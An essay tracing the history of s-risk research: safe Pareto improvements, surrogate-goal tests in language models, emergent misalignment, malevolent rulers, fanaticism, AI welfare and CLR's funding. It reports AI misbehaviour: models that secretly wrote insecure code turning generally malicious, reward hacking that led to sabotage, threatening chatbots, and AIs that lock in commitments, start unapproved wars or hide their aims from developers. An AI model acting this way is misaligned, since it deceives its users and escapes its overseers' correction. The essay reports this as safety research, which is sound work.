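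Later work has found SPIs in more games. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who is sure of winning has no reason to settle for a coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players first play a symbolic version on paper, having promised to act on the result and pay each other accordingly. In their example, the promises turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. A crash rises from −9 to −2, losing rises from 1 to 3, and winning, the best outcome under normal play, stays at 5. Since the formula raises every payoff below 5, neither driver is worse off for agreeing, whatever they expect the other to do. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable.

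### Commitment races

These schemes need agents that can make binding promises, but the same ability can cause a disaster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who care only about consequences make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first therefore gains a great deal. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

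In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of a fair share, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. Kokotajlo wrote that if humanity had built one of them and given it good values, people would wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead. LessWrong users had discussed this same preference for a dead universe over a terrible one in 2017.

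Kokotajlo argued that intelligent agents might fail to wait even if they saw the danger. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each could gain by committing before it had thought things through. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argued that AIs could differ because an AI might bind itself permanently by altering its own code, whereas people find lifelong vows hard to keep. He had once resolved to follow updateless decision theory from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

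Kokotajlo was not certain that this was a big problem, and nobody seems to have settled the question. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could avoid the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He still thought his proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a catastrophe.

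### When is work on conflict worth doing?

Jesse Clifton's March 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, made bargaining between AI systems a main subject of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. It also covered surrogate goals. The center says the agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Other researchers published agendas on cooperation and multi-agent risks the same year, but s-risks were less central to them.

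By 2022, Clifton and his colleagues were asking whether work aimed specifically at conflict between AIs would make any difference. It wouldn't if highly capable AIs always avoided conflicts that hurt them all. It would also be redundant if ordinary alignment work, which tries to make AIs do what their overseers want, was both enough to prevent such conflicts and the only way to prevent them.

They doubted both conditions. Parties sometimes fight because they can't prove how strong they are or guarantee that they'll keep a promise, and better technology might remove those causes. But it wouldn't help agents that had made incompatible commitments or wanted to see their rivals suffer. Even an AI that faithfully served its overseers could start a war they would never have approved, for instance if its design locked in a bad way of bargaining, or if a catastrophe left it with nobody to consult.

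They tentatively recommended research on how AIs should bargain, to keep aligned systems from locking in catastrophic decisions, and on how preferences such as spite arise in training. Research on spite might be useful even if alignment failed, because developers could change the training data to make an AI less spiteful before it learned to hide its aims from them. CLR's two current agendas, on SPIs and on the personas of language models, broadly follow this division.

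### Will advanced AIs use SPIs anyway?

CLR's current plan for SPIs, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, dates from April 2026. In it, DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without CLR's help, since SPIs benefit everyone. But he thinks this is not overwhelmingly likely, and that the stakes are high enough to justify making it more likely.

He worries mainly that AIs or their developers will rule out SPIs by mistake. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either sees what the other has done. An AI could promise to back down if the other's demand proved incompatible with its own, but then the other would have a reason to demand more. Sensible safety rules could also rule out SPIs. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone, the AI can never adopt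 a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

Even if SPIs remain possible, agents may refuse them. An SPI is safe only if the agents keep their original strategies, and they may change them if they expect conflict to be harmless. In the desert example, once a clash does little harm, Aliceland's parliament could appoint a hard-liner who always demands the desert. Bobbesia's commission, still under orders to treat a clash as −5, would back down every time and get 0. If Bobbesia foresees this, it may not sign. Two parties could also prefer different SPIs and get stuck arguing over which to use.

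DiGiovanni argues that the other party would have less to fear if an agent made the same demands whether or not its counterpart took part in the SPI. Some researchers want a stricter rule, that the agent's demands should also match what it would have asked for if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of an SPI, meets the first condition but not the stricter one. DiGiovanni doesn't know whether the stricter rule is necessary. If it is, developers may have to put surrogate goals in place before any other bargaining decisions, and could lose the chance to use them if they wait too long.

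CLR plans to test whether language models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and to ask AI companies to take precautions that require little effort. DiGiovanni expects models to fail clearly on perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he isn't sure that results from today's models will apply to later ones. He has found that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. He wants to be ready to hand over more of the research to models as they improve.

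### Testing surrogate goals in language models

The first experiments with surrogate goals in language models appeared the same month. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertising listing or it will spend money spreading rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

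The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and tell the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. The third split the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation. Because the last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that the threat was harmless. This deals with the problem of the commissioner who knows that no war will follow. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model to do the translation.

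Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method both matched the model's ordinary responses closely, but the simple prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the methods had changed how the models responded to burning money in general. The three-prompt method changed their behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning, so it was the best overall.

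The models needed a lot of guidance before the test could work. Some tended never to give in to threats, which would have made matching responses trivial. Others gave in just as readily to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The researchers fine-tuned the models in April 2024, and those models are now far behind the best ones.

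The experiments also tested only the victim's side. They showed that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, but not that a threatener would believe this and change targets. Both obstacles Baumann named depend on what the threatener knows and believes, so they remain unresolved. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

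### From bargaining to personas

The other line of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is about the character of language models. CLR uses "persona" to mean a bundle of traits that tend to go together. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* concentrates on traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and attributes this choice to uncertainty about the future. Researchers can't examine the systems they are worried about, and no single path to catastrophe stands out as especially likely, so they look for findings that would be useful in many scenarios. One real case the agenda cites is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was briefly prone to making threats.

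A malicious persona matters more for s-risks than most alignment failures do. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them for their resources, while a sadistic or vengeful one might keep them alive to hurt them. Spite also makes the bargaining problem harder. Surrogate goals work because the threatener wants the 30 and doesn't care whether a warehouse burns or a sphere appears. They fail if the threatener enjoys the victim's loss, because it will then burn the warehouse.

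The best-known finding in this area is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it malicious in general. In the original experiments, which *Nature* published in 2026, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no such answers.

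The same experiments help explain why. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming malicious, so the code alone didn't cause the change. The malicious model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly sabotage its users, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. Other training data can also trigger the change. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, told USC Dornsife that a model taught that Paris is the capital of Germany began making racist remarks and talking about killing humans.

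The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original paper and on two follow-ups. One found that emergent misalignment can also arise from examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The other found that it can arise even when the training examples show no misaligned behaviour, so removing bad examples from the data may not be enough to prevent it.

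CLR then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, but the researchers wanted the model to learn only the capitals. They trained it with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, in capitals. This probably worked because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training changed the model's general behaviour less. Similarly, telling a model that it is malicious while training it on insecure code can keep it from becoming malicious later.

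OpenAI researchers found internal features corresponding to a toxic persona in models with emergent misalignment, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the misalignment. Anthropic found that reward hacking in a realistic training environment led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage. Telling the model during training that such hacks were acceptable reduced misaligned behaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still hacked its tests more than 99 per cent of the time.

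### Would this have happened without the s-risk motive?

Someone would probably have discovered emergent misalignment without CLR. CLR was one of several collaborators, the effect appears after ordinary fine-tuning, and any company that sells a model needs to know whether a narrow fault can make it behave badly in general. Inoculation prompting would very likely exist without CLR too, though perhaps a little later or with less testing, since CLR describes some of Anthropic's work on the technique as concurrent with its own.

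The companies also didn't need to share CLR's motive. CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* says that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk, so someone worried only about extinction could choose the same project. This makes the work easier to spread, but it also makes its popularity weak evidence that people in AI safety now give more priority to s-risks.

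The case that the motive mattered is stronger for surrogate goals and SPIs. Yudkowsky found the basic trick independently and dropped it, while researchers at FRI and their collaborators spent years working out the conditions under which it works, developing the mathematics and running experiments. Game theorists had already studied threats, binding commitments and programs that read each other's code, so another group might have reached SPIs through work on arms control or automated negotiation. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is a war over oil. But few of those game theorists had reason to spend years on how to make a carried-out threat harmless, a problem that matters most to people who fear that threats could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

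Within the persona research, the s-risk motive is clearest in the work on spite. CLR has been testing whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If two players divide 10 points, a player who wants points and a player who wants its rival to lose will make the same moves, so the training rewards both equally. They behave differently only in other kinds of games, such as one in which a player can give up 1 point to take 5 from its rival, which only the spiteful player would do. CLR had not published the results when it described the project in its review of 2025.

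## How did cruel rulers and sentient machines become causes of their own?

In 2017, Max Daniel thought that evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the problem of suffering risks. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who were from the same circle, later devoted a long post to it. Althaus had helped introduce the term "s-risk", and Baumann had named surrogate goals. They published the post on the EA Forum on 29 April 2020, according to the forum's topic page *risks from malevolent actors*, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) paid for Althaus's part of the work.

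### Three dictators and four traits

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) begins with Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After a failed attempt to kill Hitler in 1944, his executioners hanged the plotters with piano wire and filmed it. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had the film shown again and again.

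The post describes what such people share using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a willingness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, and psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt or empathy. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. These traits tend to occur together, and most people have a little of some of them. Althaus and Baumann were worried about the rare person who would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to consolidate power.

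They were careful about causation. Historians may look harder for signs of malice in leaders who did great harm, and power may corrupt people who were ordinary to begin with. They even conceded that fanatical ideologies had plausibly mattered much more to history than anyone's personality. They chose personality anyway, partly because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies, and partly because leaders with similar beliefs behave differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. (They also inherited a state that Stalin had already remade, so the comparison isn't clean.)

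Technology links malevolent rulers to s-risks. Such a ruler is probably more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, which makes conflict more dangerous. A dictator with an obedient superintelligent AI and an immortal copy of his own mind could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain his sadism. This could happen without a failure of AI alignment in the usual sense, since the AI would be doing what its owner wanted.

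### A test that a liar can't pass

A clever liar can fake the answers to a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann wanted measures that people can't manipulate. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, though a charming candidate might have fooled them too. Brain scans might one day show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when they see others in pain.

Existing tests also measure partly the wrong traits. The best-known psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other impulsiveness and reactive anger. People who score high on both are likely to end up in prison. Researchers who study prisoners will seldom meet people who are cruel but self-controlled, who may end up in government instead.

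Althaus and Baumann proposed using better tests to screen candidates for a small number of very powerful jobs, much as governments use security clearances. They also recommended promoting democracy, reducing polarization and electing more women, because men more often have elevated dark traits. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, Althaus and Baumann would screen the first people to be copied. They would also screen anyone whose feedback trains a very powerful AI, and avoid training environments that reward AIs for something like malice.

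Althaus and Baumann's most contentious proposals concerned genetics. Genes account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality, so parents who select embryos for other reasons could also avoid those with extreme genetic scores for dark traits, say above the 99th percentile. Althaus and Baumann suggested that personal genomics companies could collect the data for these scores. They also recognised that a regime might select against rebelliousness and call it antisocial, just as it might use a personality test to brand its opponents psychopaths. They did not advocate genetic enhancement in itself, and they considered it premature to campaign publicly for this kind of selection.

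### How much does one ruler's character matter?

One reader tried to check the historical argument with arithmetic. If only one person in a hundred has traits as extreme as Hitler's, Mao's and Stalin's, and each atrocity needed such a person, the odds of getting all three by chance are one in a million. The reader concluded that something was wrong with the model. Somebody replied that countries don't pick rulers at random. If people in that top 1 per cent are 99 times as likely as others to seize power in an unstable country, half of all such rulers would come from that group, and the odds of three in a row would be one in eight. If they are only nine times as likely, their share falls to about 8 per cent and the odds to roughly one in 1,700. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly political chaos favours such people, and commenters only guessed at that. Althaus and Baumann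 claimed only that dark traits make atrocities more likely, not that atrocities require them.

Another commenter thought institutions explained more than character. He argued that dictators stay in power by rewarding a small group of supporters, and that they torture when it helps them control dissent. As evidence, he said torture was more common in dictatorships that allow several parties than in one-party states, which would be odd if it mainly reflected the ruler's sadism. A researcher who had begun working with Althaus checked the data and found that, across 967 country-years from 1985 to 1996, dictatorships with more than one legal party averaged 3.1 on a scale of torture and the others 2.8, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The commenter agreed that with such a small difference, personality could still matter a lot.

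A sceptic doubted that anyone would use the tests, since psychologists can already test for psychopathy and employers mostly don't ask them to. The reply was that thousands of American companies used honesty tests in the 1980s, and employers ran about 1.7 million lie-detector tests in 1985, three years before such tests became illegal. This shows that employers will buy even a bad test. But a company can require job applicants to take a test much more easily than voters can require a president to take one.

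Several readers feared that the tests would lead to witch hunts. One suggested letting people with high scores live normal lives, so that they would have less reason to fight the tests. The authors' side answered that results should stay confidential and should bar people only from very influential positions. Another reader doubted that sadism was worse for the long-term future than the other dark traits, apart from the special s-risk it poses. The authors' side agreed that this was unclear, and guessed that Hitler and Stalin were more Machiavellian and narcissistic than sadistic. If they were right, the connection with s-risks is weaker, because sadism is the trait that most directly gives a ruler a reason to create suffering.

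A commenter on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* who worked on British government institutions complained that the post had neglected politics. The authors apologized and said this was mainly because of their "lack of knowledge in this space". Later in the thread, a commenter who was apparently Althaus said he had grown more pessimistic about clever technological remedies and more hopeful about investigative journalism and whistleblower support.

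### Malevolence without s-risks

The 2020 post uses the term s-risk and cites Tomasik to support its claim that keeping malevolent people from power is good on almost any moral view, but the cause spread without depending on either. *Risks from malevolent actors*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, credits the post but introduces the danger as catastrophes that could harm many people alive today or affect the long-term future. 80,000 Hours now rates the problem "sometimes recommended". The forum's topic page lists s-risk as a related entry and gives an apparently older rating of "potential highest priority area".

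About four years after the original post, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* took up its proposal for tests. It suggested trying them first at effective altruist organizations and then spreading them through human resources firms. It listed "mainstream potential" among the reasons for optimism. Employers may want to avoid hiring psychopaths even if they have no opinion about the distant future.

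The broader framing can attract wider support, because people who disagree about whether humanity's survival is good can agree about keeping a Stalin out of office. It also changes what counts as success. An employer would be happy with a test that keeps vain and reckless executives from running companies. Someone worried about s-risks cares most about a few people who might use absolute power to torture, and the same test could miss them.

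### Counting the victims of fanaticism

Althaus later returned, with co-authors, to the subject that he and Baumann had set aside as crowded. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which cites work from as late as October 2025, defines fanaticism by a "fanatical triad". Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including extreme violence. The most dangerous form combines all three. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who revised his beliefs in response to evidence, might change his mind, and someone full of hatred who rejects violence is unlikely to kill anyone.

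The post attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanaticism. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War. The authors compiled 116 episodes of mass violence that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed about 266 million. The ten worst caused 181 million of these deaths, or 68 per cent.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share given in the post |
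|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors, under any kind of regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |

The first two rows classify deaths by motive and the last two by type of regime, so the categories overlap. Regimes that were both fanatical and totalitarian caused about 138 million deaths. The shares imply a total of roughly 253 million, not 266 million. The fanatical share would be about 65 per cent of the larger figure, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

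The choice of which deaths to count matters more. The authors left out accidental famines, pandemics, the killing of farm animals, and the slave trades, most of whose victims died before 1800. They split the Second World War into three entries and admitted that this and many of their other classifications were debatable. They counted only intentional killing because they thought it reveals what people want for its own sake. They argue that as technology gives people more control over the world, fewer deaths will come from disease or hunger and more of what happens will reflect somebody's wishes.

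A critic called this circular, since a list restricted to deliberate killing will naturally be full of people with murderous beliefs. A co-author replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage, so the result could have been different. That answers the charge fairly, but it doesn't settle the coding problem, because people who judge someone "fanatical" already know what happened.

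### Why a fanatic might want hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics who may believe that their enemies deserve to suffer, and who may count everyone who disagrees with them as an enemy. A conqueror who wants land has little reason to go on hurting people once they submit, but a fanatic of this kind still has a reason to hurt them after they surrender. The paper argues that he might still want to punish them after long reflection, and that advanced AI would make it easy to punish enormous numbers of people for as long as he liked.

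The researchers themselves had found this far-fetched until they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met their inclusion criteria. They asked participants whether they agreed that, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. To count as a worrying case, a person had to agree with this, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

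These figures need a lot of caution, as the authors say. The samples came from the internet and did not represent whole countries, many people contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it. Wanting to create hell correlated modestly with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37) and with sadism (0.25). The survey had no comparison group of ambitious conquerors without an ideology.

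Another difficulty with the religious version of the scenario is that Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God. The authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and expect most believers to find the idea blasphemous. They worry about confused or self-serving interpretations of scripture, and about an AI so eager to please its owner that it makes the owner's scriptures come true without being asked.

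In 2012 a LessWrong commenter worried that an AI guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes might create hell for some share of all beings. The fanaticism post gives a reason for that worry. Someone who believes that scripture is perfect may not want to become more open-minded, so an AI that helped him become the person he wants to be could make him more zealous. The post argues that even if such people permanently controlled only 1 per cent of the reachable universe, they could still cause astronomical suffering, and their neighbours might be unable or unwilling to stop them.

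### Who decides what is fanatical?

An Indonesian-born sociologist objected that the post looked for danger in the wrong place, citing the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66. Between 500,000 and a million people died in them, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments that professed freedom and reason. One author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and called the episode a betrayal of liberal principles. Other readers pointed out that communists excuse Stalin in much the same way. The author answered that liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press to correct their mistakes, whereas a one-party state abolishes such checks by design.

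The asymmetry is real, but the reply also shows how flexible the category of fanaticism is. If a liberal state's motive for helping with a massacre counts as fanaticism, it is harder to use the historical record as evidence against liberalism.

Another critic thought wild animal suffering was at least a thousand times bigger a problem than fanaticism. The author replied that nature lovers might accept a bargain like the one Tomasik had imagined between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, but that there is nothing to bargain over with someone who wants his enemies to suffer.

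A reader also warned that longtermism could produce fanatics, because a vast enough future seems to justify anything done now. The author agreed. Effective altruist organizations had tried to guard against the same danger in their 2019 writing guidelines.

The fanaticism post still refers to s-risks throughout and cites CLR's research on conflict. It suggests that deliberate harm and conflict plausibly account for most expected future suffering, a view very different from Daniel's. Yet many other people in AI policy already support most of its recommendations, such as protecting AI models from theft and preventing coups that use AI. A more distinctive proposal is that any constitution for space should prohibit the deliberate infliction of extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Someone who opposed coups only because they destroy democracy might not think to include this. The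 post also recommends that developers give AIs a humane character, a concern CLR has pursued through its work on malicious personas.

### From suffering subroutines to AI welfare

A prohibition on torturing any sentient being is hard to apply without knowing which machines are sentient. The fanaticism post warns that outsiders may be slow to rescue digital minds if they aren't sure those minds can suffer. The same uncertainty was central to Carl Shulman's earlier idea of suffering subroutines, which Tomasik posted on Felicifia in 2011 and developed in later essays.

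In a 2014 paper, *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik applied the idea to existing reinforcement learners, which receive their rewards and punishments as numbers. He argued that these programs already mattered morally to a very small degree, and that their importance could grow as industry used more of them.

The comparison leaves it unclear which programs would be suffering. Suppose one program gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, while another gets 0 for success and −1 for failure. If both run indefinitely, the same strategy is best for each, because subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which actions are better. Calling the first program happy and the second miserable would therefore need some justification other than the sign of their rewards.

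Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, called a related danger "mind crime". To understand people, an AI might simulate them in such detail that the simulations were conscious, and then delete them when it had finished. The book reached many more readers than Tomasik's website. Shulman's later writing with Bostrom on how humans and digital minds could share a world is one of the clearest personal links between Felicifia and academic work on the subject.

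Philosophers also took up the moral status of machines independently of the forums. Hilary Putnam discussed the civil rights of robots in 1964. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, was warning against creating artificial suffering by 2009, and in 2021 he called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that knowingly risked producing artificial consciousness. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that an AI with the same relevant psychological properties as a human would deserve the same moral consideration. The two traditions overlapped, since Metzinger, Althaus and Gloor all helped write a 2015 policy paper for the Effective Altruism Foundation. But Metzinger had already reached his view by then, and a field of AI welfare would very probably exist without Felicifia.

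*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, including the philosopher David Chalmers, did the most to bring the subject to AI companies. It argued that conscious or robustly agentic AI was a realistic possibility in the near future, and recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Anthropic cited the report when it announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, but the announcement mentioned neither Tomasik nor suffering risks. That August the company let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and its 2026 constitution for Claude treats the model's moral status as a serious open question.

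Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that there was no evidence of conscious AI and that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people would form attachments to them and demand rights on their behalf. He objects to treating present systems as possible victims, and his objection would apply even if no one had mentioned s-risks.

Leaving out s-risks made the subject much easier for a company to act on. Anthropic could give a chatbot a way to leave a conversation without its staff having to accept a forecast about the future of whole galaxies or agree on how much weight to give suffering. Newer research also covers what might be good for an AI, including whether it has preferences worth respecting. People focused on reducing suffering had less reason to study this. The grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures, which grew out of the s-risk community,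 has funded both this field and work on malevolence.

Some of the original concerns do not fit the new framing well. A model that talks to customers has a name and a developer, and it can complain. An exit button on a chatbot does nothing for Shulman's subroutines, which would be buried inside a larger system, or for Bostrom's simulated people, who might exist for a few seconds in a computation that no human ever inspects.

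## Where did the money go?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded 20,000 dollars to Kaj Sotala, who was working at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Elon Musk had put 10 million dollars into the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme, and Open Philanthropy added 1,186,000. Sotala's project was about whether deep learning systems can learn moral concepts the way people do (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*). Kumar's summary never mentions suffering risks, so the grant is evidence of little more than that someone at FRI could get money for ordinary AI safety research. The grant was also small. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 75 times as much, 1.5 million dollars, for Nick Bostrom to set up a research centre at Oxford.

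Open Philanthropy's grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in July 2019 was much larger, at 1 million dollars over two years, and paid for some of EAF's research and general operations. In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy agreed that preventing suffering mattered, but it thought that speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully, and it had "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work so far. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasize objectives that different value systems share, which was also the aim of that year's writing guidelines. Open Philanthropy counted the grant as part of its work on growing the effective altruism community, so a total based on its AI safety category would leave it out.

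The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly FRI, lists Open Philanthropy among its institutional donors but does not give amounts. The listing may refer only to the 2019 grant, since CLR was part of EAF at the time.

### Shortfall and recovery

By the end of 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was short of money. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* attributes this to "recent events", probably the collapse that November of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which had been a major source of money for effective altruism. CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and some staff volunteered for lower pay, which stretched its reserves to six months. It asked for at least 750,000 dollars to extend them to nine months, hoping to win a large institutional grant in the meantime. If all of that money was for the three extra months, CLR was spending roughly 250,000 dollars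 a month.

In the same appeal, CLR argued that people who did not put s-risks first also had reasons to donate. It pointed out that its work on conflict between AI systems addressed other dangers too, that few organizations studied acausal interactions (between agents that cannot affect each other), and that its summer fellows had gone on to jobs elsewhere in the field. So not all of CLR's donors gave to support its mission of reducing s-risks.

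CLR's best-documented recent support comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and sometimes other wealthy donors to make. SFF recommended 200,000 dollars for CLR in 2025. In 2026 it recommended 207,000 from Tallinn and 155,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy. All of this was general support.

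The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a panel of evaluators how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and software turns their answers into grants. In the 2025 round, six evaluators worked on the main track, including two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, SFF recommended 200,000 dollars for CLR, about 0.6 per cent of the round's 34.33 million. The main track allocated none of this. Evaluators on a track concerned with freedom allocated 83,000 dollars, and a simulated evaluator that averages everybody's answers allocated the other 117,000. The main track's zero means only that its evaluators would have spent their share elsewhere first, not that they considered CLR worthless.

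The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) set out to raise $400,000 for 2026. It wanted to hire one to three researchers to study the personas of language models, one to study when it is safe to intervene against s-risks, and someone to coordinate the community. The money would also pay for computing and help keep a year's reserves. The $362,000 from SFF's 2026 round is close to that target, though CLR may have been counting on some of it already.

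### What the CLR Fund paid for

CLR also pools donations in the CLR Fund, whose managers award grants to outside people and projects but are not allowed to fund CLR itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026, totaling about $1.63 million at $1.25 to the pound. The table sorts them by subject and date of first payment, with later top-ups counted in the original period.

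| Subject | 2018–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023–March 2026 | All grants | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and cooperation, including multi-agent AI | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 821,000 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 138,000 |
| Animals, minds and moral values | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 214,000 |
| Behaviour of neural networks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 24,000 |
| AI strategy, governance and ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 175,000 |
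| Study, careers and unspecified projects | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 261,000 |
| All subjects | 13 | 15 | 18 | 46 | 1,633,000 |

Some of these placements are debatable, especially for scholarships, which appear under a subject only if the student's research clearly belonged there.

The first grant on the list gave $26,000 to the research group Rethink Priorities, mainly for the survey of effective altruists' views on population ethics that David Althaus had proposed. The managers expected that effective altruists would cooperate more easily if they knew one another's values better, and thought open discussion might lead some people to change their priorities. They also thought nobody else was likely to fund the survey. Part of the money went to another survey, on attitudes to helping wild animals.

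The managers then made two grants for work on wild animals. In September 2019 they gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative, although they did not think such research served the fund's main priorities. They hoped it would increase concern for preventing suffering, and admitted that having a lot of money available had influenced them. In August 2020 they gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, arguing that careful work on the subject might change people's moral outlook for a long time. Brian Tomasik, one of the managers, had recommended something close to this in 2012. The managers also worried about activists who might, for example, call for the destruction of rainforests, and they wanted to check whether such work was "robustly valuable" before paying for more.

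They funded very little else. Work on animals, minds and moral values received 26 per cent of the money in the first period and 8 per cent in the last. A philosophy student got 8,000 pounds in 2022 for research on wild animal suffering in the long run. Another researcher got 7,000 dollars, mostly to study the ethics of panspermia, the seeding of other planets with life. Panspermia was part of the first scenario Tomasik posted on Felicifia in 2011.

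Conflict and cooperation received half of all the money, and 70 per cent of it in 2021 and 2022. The largest grant, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in October 2021 for Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies how to build simplified games from simulations of complicated agents. He was to apply the method to AI systems that bargain. The managers disagreed about how valuable this would be, but funded it anyway. They hoped his papers would draw other researchers to bargaining problems, and that those researchers would use his tools.

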